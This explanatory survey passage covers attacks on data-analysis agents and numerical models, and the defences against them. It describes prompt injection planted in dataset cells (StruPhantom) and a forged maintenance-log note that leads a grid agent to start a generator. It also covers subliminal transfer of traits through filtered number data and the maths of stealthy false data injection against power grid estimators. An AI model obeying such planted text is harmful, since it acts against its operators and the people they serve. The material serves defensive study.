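Language models can also analyse a table by writing a program, which can refer to a column by name regardless of its position. In *TrustDABench*, a benchmark from August 2026, Shi, Liu and colleagues gave eight recent models a set of data files and the tools to run code on them. Of the 12 kinds of change that did not alter the correct answer, reordering rows or columns was among the least harmful. The use of code is a likely reason this result differs from the earlier study's, but the models and questions also differed.

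Other harmless changes had more effect. After such a change, Claude Sonnet 5 got wrong 9.1 per cent of the questions it had originally answered correctly. The figure was 13.2 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 37.0 per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the weakest model. Adding rows explicitly marked as not being observations was the most damaging change for every model. A program that averages a column will include these rows unless the model uses the label to exclude them.

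The benchmark also contains questions that the researchers made unanswerable by deleting necessary data or introducing contradictions. A model scored 1 if it refused or asked for clarification for the right reason, 0.5 if it noticed a problem but answered anyway, and 0 otherwise. GPT-5.5 had the best average, at 24.2 per cent. Across all eight models, the average was 16.5 per cent for missing information and 0.46 per cent for contradictions.

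That last figure matters most for tampering. Suppose a workbook lists the same debt as $9,500 on one sheet and $950 on another, because an attacker could edit only the second. The contradiction is the defender's best clue, but these results suggest that a model will usually pick one figure and continue. *TrustDABench* didn't involve a real attacker, and prompts that warned the models about such problems improved their scores considerably, though the scores remained low. A few lines of code that compare the two sheets would be more dependable.

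### Instructions inside table files

Feng and Pan (2025) tested the other route into an agent in *StruPhantom*. In their scenario, an attacker plants instructions in some cells of a dataset and uploads it to a public website. A user then downloads the dataset and asks an agent to analyse it. They used a Titanic passenger list and gave the attacks harmless goals, such as making the agent recommend a website that doesn't exist.

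For that goal, success rates on CSV files ranged from 12.5 to 94.4 per cent across eight agents and averaged about 60 per cent. Instructions written by hand averaged 37.5 per cent. The attack also worked on Excel, XML and JSON files, and on test agents the researchers had set up on two commercial platforms.

The way an agent read the file could matter more than the model behind it. With GPT-3.5, the attack succeeded 12.5 per cent of the time when the agent selected data by row and column, and 93.75 per cent of the time when the software searched for entries similar in meaning to the question. The other three language models were also more vulnerable with the second method, though by smaller margins. An agent that selects only the columns it needs may never load the planted cell, which would explain the gap, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause. The models are also old, so the rates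 are a poor guide to how current agents would do.

A bank can reduce the risk by leaving out columns of free text, such as names and comments, when the task doesn't need them.

### Traits that pass through number sequences

A file containing nothing but numbers can still change how a language model behaves if a developer trains the model on it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open-weight models:

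1. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than such numbers and the separators between them.
3. They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

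The student sometimes named the teacher's favourite animal far more often than before. The instruction slightly changes which digits the teacher tends to produce, and the student can pick up the preference for the animal as it learns to imitate those digits. Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models.

Nief and colleagues found further limits. The effect depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized addition and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student trained with the standard system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when given that prompt again, but in only 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

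Nief and colleagues call the phenomenon fragile, which fits their results on open models. In the original study, it also appeared reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so outsiders can't tell whether the same explanation applies to these models.

The effect is fragile, but it shows that filtering by content has a limit. The filter in step 2 was about as strict as a format rule can be, and the trait still got through because it was in the frequencies of the digits, not in any one entry. A better safeguard is to record which model produced the data and what instructions it had. Developers should also test the trained model with the system prompt they used in training, since a test with a different prompt could miss the trait.

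### An agent that acts on a forecast

An agent can also leave the numbers to a forecasting model, which it calls as a tool. Suppose the utility from the last-digit example puts an agent in charge of its reserve generator:

1. The operator instructs the agent to start the generator if the next hour's forecast is above 512 MW.
2. The agent calls the forecaster, and the software supplies the readings that the attacker has altered.
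3. The forecaster returns 512.46 instead of 511.46.
4. The agent compares 512.46 with 512 and calls the tool that starts the generator.

The agent follows the operator's instruction, uses a tool it is allowed to use, and reasons correctly from the forecast it received. The attack involves no injected text.

Suppose the attacker can't change the readings but can write to a maintenance log that the agent also reads, and adds a note telling the agent to start the generator. The forecast is correct, so checking the meters wouldn't reveal the attack. The utility can block this attack with a small program that allows a start only when the forecaster's own output is above 512. The program wouldn't stop the first attack, because the false forecast is above 512.

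To stop the first attack, the utility has to check the readings before the forecaster uses them, such as by comparing them with a second meter that the attacker doesn't control. Ma and colleagues propose a check that needs no second meter. It runs the forecaster on several shortened versions of the series and compares the forecasts, which disagree more often after tampering. Software should make these comparisons instead of the language model, because the models in TrustDABench rarely detected contradictions. Requiring a person to approve each start could stop either attack, if that person checks something other than the agent's report.

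An attacker could also combine the two routes. A note that a meter was recalibrated this morning contains no instruction, but it gives the agent a reason to accept an odd-looking reading. The experiments with inflated refunds showed that text defences are weak against such claims, so the utility would need to confirm the recalibration with whoever was supposed to have done it.

*Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of this chain. Household meters send readings to local control centres, which forecast demand. The forecasts go to virtual power plants, companies that pool many small energy sources and trade their output. Someone who controls a few meters could therefore cause a wrong market order without access to the forecaster or the trading system. The proposed defence checks and repairs readings at the control centre. This step and the transmission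 of the message must together take no more than 16 milliseconds. In tests, the defence took 14.5 milliseconds at worst, which leaves 1.5 milliseconds for transmission.

At the trading end, a language model searches the equipment logs for signs of an attack and a person reviews its findings. The model detected 77.8 per cent of the attacks in a separate test on different data. The two tests don't show how often a false reading would get past both checks and lead to a trade. Attackers could also use the logs for prompt injection, since Shi and colleagues list forged logs among the attacks they expect. The model should therefore not be able to change a trade or dismiss an alarm on its own.

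## How can a numerical model be made harder to mislead?

Even if a control centre repairs suspicious meter readings, the false ones it misses may still cause large forecast errors. Developers can also make the model itself less sensitive to small changes in its input. Some methods only make attacks fail more often in tests, while others come with a proof of robustness.

### Training on attacked rows

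Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training rows. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done as much damage to each row as the budget allows:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(h(x + δ, θ), y) ]

Here h is the model and y the correct label. The inner problem is an evasion attack and the outer one is ordinary training. One round goes like this:

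1. Take a batch of training rows.
2. Attack each row against the model as it currently stands, for instance with ten steps of projected gradient descent.
3. Compute the loss on the altered rows, keeping the original labels. A bad loan is still a bad loan after someone has disguised it.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce that loss.

Adversarial training needs new attacks for each batch because the model's parameters change after every update. If each attack takes ten steps, a training round requires eleven gradient computations, ten for the attack and one to update the parameters, compared with one in ordinary training.

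Suppose a logistic regression estimates the log-odds of default by adding declared debt to missed payments, both scaled from 0 to 1, and subtracting 1. One past borrower who defaulted has a declared debt of 0.8 and missed payments of 0.6, so the log-odds are 0.4 and the estimated probability of default is 0.60. An applicant can understate debt by up to 0.2 but can't change the record of missed payments. The attack lowers the debt to 0.6, which reduces the probability to 0.55.

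With a learning rate of 1, a training step on a defaulter's row raises each weight by that column's entry times the gap between the estimated probability and 1. On the original row, the weights rise from 1 to 1.32 for debt and 1.24 for missed payments. On the attacked row, both rise to 1.27. Training on the attacked row therefore gives less weight to debt, which applicants can falsify, and more to missed payments, which they can't.

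This gives no guarantee for a neural network. The search in step 2 finds a damaging row but not necessarily the worst one, so a stronger attack may still succeed against the finished model.

### Why the training rows should be possible ones

For tables, the attack in step 2 should respect the feasibility constraints. In the earlier loan example, asking for $1,000 less raised the applicant's log-odds of repayment by about 0.034, because the smaller monthly payment cancelled most of the gain. An attack that ignores this link could lower the loan amount and raise the monthly payment by as much as it should have fallen, for a gain of about 0.166. Training on this impossible row prepares the model for a shift about five times as large as the applicant could cause, and may make the model less able to use informative features.

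Training on impossible rows can still have some value. An attacker who ignores the constraints can also make every feasible change, so a model that resisted all of that attacker's changes would resist the feasible ones too. But training uses only the one altered row that the search happens to find. If that row has 1.6 missed payments, the model may learn to resist fractional counts of missed payments and remain exposed to changes that an applicant could make.

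### How well it works on tables

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) adapts seven hardening methods from image research and benchmarks more than 200 tabular models against CAA, the attack that combines gradients with evolutionary search. The models cover five settings in finance, healthcare and security. Some were trained with synthetic rows added to their data and others without.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) reused models from this benchmark. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five adversarially trained networks before and after CAA. The defender planned for changes of up to distance 0.3, but the attacker could make changes of up to 0.5.

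| Network | LCLD (loans) | URL (phishing) | WiDS (hospital) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 74.5 → 69.9 | 93.9 → 52.9 | 77.3 → 65.2 |
| RLN | 70.3 → 63.0 | 95.2 → 52.3 | 78.0 → 66.6 |
| VIME | 65.1 → 10.2 | 93.4 → 67.8 | 72.1 → 52.3 |
| STG | 16.7 → 13.4 | 94.3 → 89.8 | 62.6 → 45.1 |
| TabNet | 0 → 0 | 99.5 → 91.8 | 98.4 → 58.5 |

In the original CAA tests, which did not use adversarial training, TabTransformer kept 7.9 per cent accuracy on the loan data under attack and RLN kept none. Adversarial training made both much more robust. STG had kept 53.6 per cent without the training, but after it recognised few bad loans even when it was not under attack.

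As in those tests, the figures count only the rows an attacker would want to disguise (the positive class), so a model that refuses every applicant would score 100 per cent. On HELOC, a fourth dataset, about homeowners' credit, TabNet labelled every row positive and scored 100 per cent both before and after the attack. On the loan data, it labelled every row negative and scored zero. TabNet's 98.4 per cent on the hospital data is also suspicious, since the undefended network correctly labelled only about 80 per cent of the deaths.

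The loss in clean accuracy is therefore hard to judge from this table. After adversarial training, TabTransformer recognises more bad loans than the 69.5 per cent it recognised before, but the figures don't show whether it also rejects more people who would have repaid, which would lose the lender business.

The choice of hardening method may matter as much as the network. The paper's introduction reports a robust accuracy of 81.5 per cent for an adversarially trained STG on the loan data, but its results section reports 13.4 per cent. The higher figure comes from an earlier version of the paper, which used the hardening method that worked best for each network. In that version, STG recognised 82.6 per cent of bad loans before the attack. Anyone who quotes a robust accuracy for "adversarially trained STG" needs to specify the training method.

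### Hardening a foundation model through its examples

Djilani and colleagues also studied foundation models for tables, which infer their task from labelled examples in their context. They first attacked two, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with no defence. Under CAA, the two models recognised only 9.0 and 10.2 per cent of the bad loans respectively, compared with 52.6 per cent for the most robust specialised model, an undefended STG.

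They then tried two defences. Adversarial fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights in the usual way. In-context adversarial training leaves the weights alone and changes the examples:

1. Split the context into five parts and set one aside.
2. Attack rows in that part, while the model uses the other four as its context.
3. Put the altered rows back, with their correct labels.
4. Do the same with each of the other parts, then split the context differently and start again, for up to 20 passes.

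Each new attack starts from the original row, so the changes can't build up beyond the budget. The attacker and the defender are again solving a min-max problem, but the defender now chooses changes δ* to the context X:

minimise over δ* the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(h(x + δ | X + δ*, Y, θ), y) ]

TabPFNv2 behaves roughly like a weighted vote among similar examples, which suggests why including disguised examples in its context might help. Suppose the model is classifying a disguised phishing page, and the legitimate pages in its context have a combined weight of 0.6 while the phishing pages have 0.4. The model calls the page legitimate. If the context also contains a phishing page with the same disguise, that example might take half the total weight. This halves the weight of the other examples, so the vote for phishing becomes 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

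The next table again gives percentage accuracy on the positive class before and after CAA. Both defences in the table used CAA to generate their training rows.

| Model and defence | LCLD | URL | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, none | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabPFNv2, fine-tuning | 62.7 → 12.0 | 97.2 → 31.2 | 73.3 → 31.1 |
| TabPFNv2, new context | 60.4 → 41.2 | 96.2 → 69.4 | 70.7 → 51.5 |
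| TabICL, none | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| TabICL, fine-tuning | 54.4 → 20.4 | 96.6 → 22.6 | 71.6 → 32.2 |
| TabICL, new context | 60.3 → 39.6 | 97.3 → 75.6 | 76.2 → 54.7 |

Changing the context worked much better than changing the weights. The hardened foundation models were still well behind TabTransformer and RLN on the loan data, but they did not collapse on any dataset, as some of the specialised networks did. On HELOC, they kept 35.4 and 40.8 per cent, more than any specialised network except TabNet, whose 100 per cent is meaningless.

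#### What it costs

Djilani and colleagues also report results on both classes for this defence, which show how much accuracy is lost. TabPFNv2's overall accuracy on the loan data fell from 68.1 to 67.5 per cent. Among 1,000 applicants of whom 200 would default, the original model would refuse about 120 of the defaulters and 234 people who would have repaid. The hardened model would refuse about 122 defaulters and 242 people who would have repaid. The largest drop in accuracy on any dataset was 2.1 percentage points, for TabICL on the hospital data.

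The added computing time is more noticeable. A foundation model normally needs no training on a new dataset. Hardening TabPFNv2, even with CAPGD, the gradient part of CAA, took about two hours on the loan data and more than five and a half on the hospital data. Fine-tuning took about as long.

#### Trained on one attack, tested on another

Training with CAPGD alone takes less computation but has a worse problem, because it can leave a model almost as vulnerable to CAA as before. TabPFNv2's accuracy on phishing addresses rose from 47.6 to 94.7 per cent under CAPGD, but only from 25.2 to 25.9 per cent under CAA. A developer who tested the model only with CAPGD would have thought the problem nearly solved. Djilani and colleagues write that changing the context beats fine-tuning in all cases, but here it did worse than either form of fine-tuning.

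The same doubt applies to the better results, because the model was trained on CAA and then tested against it. The test was still serious, since the attacker had a larger budget and full access to the hardened context. But nobody designed an attack specifically for the defence, and the comparison with the specialised networks is uneven if their training used only gradient attacks.

The paper also proves that the method converges, meaning that the context eventually stops changing. The proof doesn't establish how many attacks the resulting model will withstand. It assumes that replacing a row with its attacked version lowers the loss under attack on average, which is close to assuming that the defence works. It also assumes that the model responds smoothly to changes, and Djilani and colleagues acknowledge that TabPFNv2 sometimes doesn't.

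#### Keeping the examples secret

An operator can also withhold the model's context examples from attackers. Djilani and colleagues built attacks on copies of TabPFNv2 given different sets of context examples, then tried those attacks on the original. On the loan data, the original model's accuracy was 9.2 per cent when the attacker had the exact context, 32.6 per cent with 10,000 examples from the same source, and 46.0 per cent with a tenth of the context. On the hospital data, the figures were 30.8, 35.4 and 36.9 per cent. Secrecy therefore helped much more on the loan data than on the hospital data in these tests, though the loan results varied considerably between runs.

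### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing leaves a trained model as it is and changes how the operator uses it. The operator makes many copies of the input, adds independent random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and combines the results. For a classifier, the copies vote. If there are two classes and the winner gets a share p of the votes, no change with an ℓ2 size below

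σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With σ = 0.25 and 90 per cent of the votes, the limit is about 0.32. This holds for any attack and any model, although the operator has to estimate p from a finite number of copies and so can only be confident of the limit to a stated degree.

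The noise suits measurements better than tables, where it produces the same kind of impossible rows as a pixel-style attack. But a forecast doesn't choose among classes, so the guarantee needs a different form.

*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) extended smoothing to forecasts of a single series, and *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) extended it to forecasts of several series at once. The forecasters in both papers give a range of possible futures. The smoothed version adds noise to the past readings, draws one possible future, and repeats this with new noise. These futures form the new forecast, and their average can serve as a single prediction.

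#### A forecaster with a jump

Suppose a forecaster repeats the latest reading, but adds 20 megawatts (MW) if that reading is above 510.5 MW. The latest reading is 510 MW, so the forecast is 510 MW. An attacker who adds 1 MW to the reading raises the forecast by 21 MW, to 531 MW.

If we now add noise with a standard deviation of 5 MW, 46 per cent of the noisy copies of the true reading are above 510.5 MW, so the average forecast is 510 + 0.46 × 20 = 519.2 MW. With the false reading, the share is 54 per cent and the average is 511 + 0.54 × 20 = 521.8 MW. The attack now moves the forecast by only 2.6 MW. However, if 510 MW was the right forecast, smoothing introduces an error of 9.2 MW on days when nobody attacks.

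Smoothing does not protect the average forecast of a linear model, because the noise cancels out. In the simple load model, raising the latest reading by 5 MW still raises the average forecast by 7 MW, however many copies the operator uses.

#### What the theorem promises

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how far an attack can shift the smoothed forecast. Let G(r) be the probability that the forecast is at or below some level r with the true readings, and G_δ(r) the same probability with the altered ones. Then for every level r,

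|G(r) − G_δ(r)| ≤ √d · ‖δ‖ / σ

where d is the number of series and ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 size of all the changes together. With one series, a change of 5 MW to one reading and noise of 20 MW, the limit is 0.25. If the clean forecast gave a 30 per cent chance of demand above 540 MW, the attacker could at most move that to somewhere between 5 and 55 per cent.

The simple load model satisfies this easily, since the largest change in any such probability is about 0.10. The change is small because the noise gives the forecasts a standard deviation of about 29 MW, much larger than the 7 MW shift. But the average forecast still moves by the full 7 MW, so the guarantee does not protect a utility that acts only on the average.

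The limit also weakens quickly. With noise of 5 MW it reaches 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than that. With ten series and noise of 20 MW it is 0.79. Some of this weakness can be avoided by calculating the limit from how much the noisy versions of the true and altered readings overlap. This gives a tighter limit of 2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1, which doesn't depend on the number of series and is about 0.10 in the example.

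Yoon and colleagues guarantee a limit on how far the forecast's quantiles move, on average, per unit of change to the input. Their explicit formula for this limit applies only as the change shrinks towards zero. For larger changes, they prove that some constant limits the shift but don't give its value. For the smoothed load model, the formula gives about 1.46 MW of movement per MW of change, exactly the same as the model's sensitivity without smoothing.

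#### Results on real series

Yoon and colleagues tested DeepAR, a neural forecaster, on data including exchange rates and road traffic. Smoothing, which adds noise to the history, usually helped against moderate and large attacks but sometimes made forecasts slightly worse under small ones. Training the model on noisy data helped against attacks of every size and, unexpectedly, tended to improve forecasts even when there was no attack. Combining the two methods often worked best against large attacks. The researchers also tried a version of smoothing that adds noise to later readings instead of the history, to limit the effect of a single false new observation. It made forecasts more consistent in many cases when the observation was very wrong.

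In Liu and colleagues' tests, the attacker can't alter the target series but can alter other series that the model reads alongside it. Besides smoothing, they tried a form of adversarial training in which a small network learns to generate attacks while the forecaster learns to withstand them. The table gives the forecasting loss, so lower is better. The number of altered series is the maximum the attacker is allowed to change.

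| Data and attack | No defence | Noisy training | Noisy training and smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, none | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| Traffic, nine series | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
| Electricity, none | 0.291 | 0.237 | 0.224 | 0.234 |
| Electricity, one series | 0.436 | 0.592 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
| Electricity, nine series | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |
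| Wikipedia page views, none | 0.165 | 0.087 | 0.080 | 0.233 |
| Wikipedia page views, nine series | 0.628 | 0.436 | 0.445 | 0.219 |

(The electricity rows use an attack that picks the altered series partly at random. The others use a fixed choice.)

The smoothed model had also trained on noisy data, so comparing the second and third columns shows what smoothing itself adds. In these rows, it adds very little and sometimes does harm. When the attacker could alter one electricity series, all three defences did worse than no defence. Adversarial training was clearly the best defence against attacks on many series, but on Wikipedia page views it raised the loss by more than 40 per cent when there was no attack. The results vary a lot between series, so small differences in the table mean little.

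The theorem doesn't cover these attacks. The noise had a standard deviation of 10 per cent of each reading, while the attacker could change any reading by up to half of the largest value in the window. If the attacker changed just one reading by the full amount allowed, the limit with ten series would already be about 16, and any limit above 1 is useless. The experiments therefore show only how smoothing fared against particular attacks, as they would for a method with no certificate. Both papers also design their attacks against the unsmoothed forecaster. An adaptive attacker would average the gradient over many noisy copies of the input and might do more damage.

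### Checking every case in a tree ensemble

Tree ensembles can be attacked even though they have no useful gradient. Djilani and colleagues found that attacks built on a foundation model can carry over to two common kinds of ensemble, random forests and XGBoost. But the structure of trees also helps the defender. Each threshold in a tree cuts the input space in two, so every leaf corresponds to a box, such as all applicants with debts below $8,000 and incomes above $40,000, and the tree gives the same output throughout that box. A defender can check whether any of the boxes an attacker could reach changes the decision.

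Consider a lender that refuses anyone whose total from two trees is above 0.5:

- The first tree gives 0.6 if card debt is above $8,000, and −0.2 otherwise.
- The second gives 0.1 if card debt is above $9,000. Otherwise it gives 0.75 for an income above $40,000 and 0.9 for a lower one.

(The second tree looks perverse by itself, but later trees in an ensemble often correct the earlier ones.) An applicant with $9,500 of debt and an income of $38,000 scores 0.7, and the lender refuses the loan. Suppose an applicant can misstate the debt by up to $2,000 and the income by up to $3,000. The attacker can then reach all five boxes:

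| Card debt | Income | First tree | Second tree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $8,000 | Up to $40,000 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Up to $8,000 | Above $40,000 | −0.2 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| $8,000 to $9,000 | Up to $40,000 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| $8,000 to $9,000 | Above $40,000 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| Above $9,000 | Any | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The lowest total is 0.55, so no change within the budget gets this applicant the loan. This proof covers adaptive attacks and attacks that nobody has invented yet. If the lender had set its threshold at 0.6, the same table would have shown that an attack could succeed by stating a debt of $8,000 and an income above $40,000.

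A quicker check takes the lowest output of each tree separately and adds them up. Here that gives −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, which wrongly suggests that the applicant could get approved. The two outputs can't occur together, because one needs a debt of at most $8,000 and the other a debt above $9,000. If the quick check finds no possible attack, none exists, but it can fail to clear a decision that is secure.

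#### Where the calculation becomes too large

A defender can check a single tree by looking at each leaf once. In an ensemble, the number of leaf combinations can multiply with each added tree, so a hundred trees with 64 leaves each have 64¹⁰⁰ combinations. Most are contradictory or out of the attacker's reach, and good solvers skip large groups of them, but the worst case still takes exponential time, as it does for an attacker who uses integer programming.

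A compromise is to check small groups of trees exactly and add up the lowest total from each group. With 50 pairs, there are at most 50 × 64², or 204,800, combinations to check. This gives a limit at least as tight as treating every tree separately does, and larger groups give tighter limits but take more computation. A defender can also stop a slow calculation early and treat the row as unproven.

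Relations between columns make the calculation harder, but a proof of robustness remains valid if the defender leaves them out. If no change within the budget can mislead the model, then no change that also respects those relations can. However, some rows will fail the check because of attacks that no real applicant could carry out.

#### Growing trees with the attacker in mind

To improve a model that a proof has shown is easy to mislead, developers change how they build its trees. Ordinary training chooses the threshold that best separates the good and bad training rows. Robust training chooses the threshold that separates them best after each bad row has moved as far as the budget allows.

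Suppose a lender has records of ten past loans, five of them bad. Splitting them at a card debt of $8,000 classifies all ten correctly, but three of the bad borrowers were less than $500 above that line. If applicants can hide $500 of debt, this split classifies only seven correctly. Splitting on missed payments classifies nine correctly, and applicants can't change that record. Ordinary training produces the first split and robust training the second, so with robust training the lender accepts one error in ten to avoid making three when applicants hide debt.

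The developer can then verify the finished ensemble on a set of test rows and report the share of decisions that are both correct and proven secure. This is a stronger measure than accuracy under CAA because a better attack can't lower it, but it applies only to those rows, that version of the model and that budget. A lender that retrains every month has to repeat the check every month, and a proof that allowed for $2,000 of hidden debt doesn't cover an applicant who hides $3,000.

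## Can false data be caught before the model uses it?

A lender can use a credit report to find out a single applicant's true debt before running the scorer, and then it doesn't need a proof about how much debt the applicant could hide. The control centre of an electricity grid receives readings from hundreds or thousands of meters every few seconds, so software has to check them. Engineers have published methods for finding bad meter readings since at least 1970. These methods work because the laws of electricity determine how the readings relate to each other.

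### The residual test

A grid is a network of lines that meet at points called buses, such as substations. In a common simplified model, the power flowing along a line is

flow = (θ₁ − θ₂) / X

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the voltage angles at its two ends and X is its reactance, roughly its opposition to alternating current. An operator who knows all the angles can calculate every flow. Meters can't usually measure the angles directly, but they measure the flows and the power entering or leaving each bus. With m readings and n unknown angles, the relation is

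z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x the list of angles, e the meters' errors, and H a grid of numbers with m rows and n columns, which the operator calculates from the layout and reactances of the lines. There are more readings than unknowns, so the operator looks for the angles that fit them best. This is state estimation, and the usual solution is weighted least squares:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

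W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The software then computes the residuals, z − Hx̂, and raises an alarm if their overall size exceeds a threshold τ. The operator sets τ based on an acceptable rate of false alarms.

Suppose three meters measure the same quantity and read 100, 101 and 99, each with a typical error of 1. H is a column of three ones, and the estimate is the average, 100. The residuals are 0, 1 and −1, and their squares add up to 2. A threshold of about 6 for this sum would cause a false alarm 5 per cent of the time.

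If an attacker adds 10 to only the first meter, the estimate rises to 103.3 and the sum rises to about 68.7, which sets off the alarm. But if the attacker adds 10 to all three meters, they read 110, 111 and 109. The estimate rises to 110, but the residuals are still 0, 1 and −1, so the sum stays at 2.

### False data injection

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same trick works on any grid that fits this model. They had first published the result in 2009. The attacker picks the errors c to introduce into the angles and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

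(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH cancels out. The new residuals are

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The false readings produce the same residuals as the true ones, so they pass the test if the true readings do. Dán and Sandberg (2010) explain in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems* that this happens because, apart from the meters' ordinary errors, the false readings describe a state that the grid could really be in.

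An attacker may need to control only a few meters. Most entries in H are zero because each line connects only two buses, so a false angle at one bus affects only the meters nearby. On five standard test grids with between 9 and 300 buses, Liu and colleagues always found an attack that needed four meters. To introduce a chosen error into a chosen angle on the largest grid, the attacker needed at most 27 of the 1,122 meters. An attacker who couldn't choose which meters to compromise needed between 30 and 70 per cent of them for a reasonable chance of success on the larger grids.

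A variant of the attack stays within the tolerance that the threshold allows for ordinary errors. In the three-meter example, adding 2.4 to one meter's reading moves the estimate by 0.8 and raises the sum of squares only to 5.84, just under the threshold. An attacker who controls too few meters for an attack of the form Hc can use only this variant, and the error it can cause is limited.

The attacker's main obstacle is learning H, which changes with daily maintenance and equipment failures. Normally only the control centre has the current version. The linear model is also an approximation that is less accurate on large grids, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that experienced operators might notice something odd. Later researchers adapted the attack to the nonlinear model by adding h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂) to the readings, where h is the nonlinear formula that replaces H.

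### Which meters to protect

An operator can protect some meters from the attacker, for example by encrypting their messages and using tamper-proof equipment. Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, proved that this stops attacks of the form Hc if and only if all n angles can be determined from the protected meters alone.

Let H_P contain only the rows of H for the protected meters. An attacker can't alter those readings, so H_P c must be zero. If the protected meters determine every angle, the only solution is c = 0, which means there is no attack. If they don't, some nonzero c also satisfies the equation, and the attacker can introduce that error through the unprotected meters. In the three-meter example, protecting any one meter is enough to prevent this attack.

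The operator therefore needs to protect at least as many meters as there are unknown angles, which is about 300 of the 1,122 meters on the largest test grid. The protection also has to start at the sensor, because encryption doesn't stop a physically tampered meter from sending false readings.

Dán and Sandberg show that the cost can be much lower if one device protects all the readings from a substation. Full protection then requires every substation to be protected or directly connected to one that is. This condition is not always sufficient, so their method starts with a set of protected substations that meets it and adds more until no hidden attack is possible. For operators who can't afford full protection, they also give methods for choosing the devices that most increase the number of meters an attacker must compromise.

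Independent measurements of the angles work similarly. A phasor measurement unit measures a bus's voltage angle directly. If the attacker can't alter that value, the corresponding entry in c must be zero. The units are expensive, though, and many grids have equipment that will stay in service for decades.

### Changing the lines

Operators steer power flows with devices that change the reactance of some lines. They can also use these devices to change H, so that an attacker who learned the old H computes false readings that don't fit the new one, which is called a moving target defence.

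Suppose two parallel lines of equal reactance carry 180 MW between two buses, 90 MW each. The operator raises the reactance of the second line by 25 per cent, and the flows become 100 and 80 MW. An attacker who still believes the lines are equal adds 10 MW to each reading, giving 110 and 90. But the flows must now be in the ratio 5 to 4, and the closest pair in that ratio is about 111.0 and 88.8. The squared residuals add up to about 2.4.

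With typical meter errors of 1 MW and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the alarm threshold is 3.84, and the operator would catch this attack only about a third of the time. An attack twice as large would set off the alarm about 88 per cent of the time. If the operator had raised the reactance of both lines by 25 per cent, the flows would still be equal and the attack would be completely hidden.

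Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018) show in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids* that when H is changed to H′, an old attack Hc stays hidden if some other set of errors c′ gives H′c′ = Hc. They tried two attacks on a grid with four lines, changing each line in turn by 20 per cent. Each change exposed only one of the two attacks.

They therefore choose the changes that make the angle between the set of readings possible under H and the set possible under H′ as large as they can. On a 14-bus grid with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 2,000, a large enough change gave 97 per cent of random attacks a detection probability above 0.95. Fewer than a tenth of random changes of up to 2 per cent, the kind used in earlier work, gave even 90 per cent of attacks a detection probability of 0.9.

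In the flow formula, a line's reactance affects the readings only through the difference between the angles at its ends. If the attacker's false angles leave that difference unchanged on every adjustable line, H and H′ produce the same false readings, whatever the operator does with the devices. The 14-bus grid has 13 unknown angles and only six adjustable lines, so the attacker still has at least seven independent ways to shift the estimate undetected. Random attacks don't test this gap because they almost never leave all those differences unchanged, but someone who knows where the devices are could look for an attack that does. Protecting seven well-chosen meters as well could close the gap, whereas protection alone would need about twice as many.

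#### What it costs

The operator normally sets the reactances to keep generation cheap, so changing them to expose attacks costs money even when nobody attacks. At 6 pm on the day Lakshminarayana and Yau simulated, making 80 per cent of attacks detectable with a probability of 0.9 raised the generation cost by 0.96 per cent, and making 90 per cent detectable raised it by 2.31 per cent. They cite earlier estimates that a hidden attack could raise costs by up to 28 per cent and cause lines to trip. The defence is cheaper when demand is low, because the lines have spare capacity.

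Small changes to line reactance can have little effect on power losses. *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) cites a study of the 14-bus grid that found nearly 10,000 combinations of changes, each within 20 per cent, that kept power losses within 1 per cent. The difficulty is finding combinations that also expose attacks. *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids* (2021) gives 20 to 50 per cent of a line's reactance as the typical limit on the changes the devices can make.

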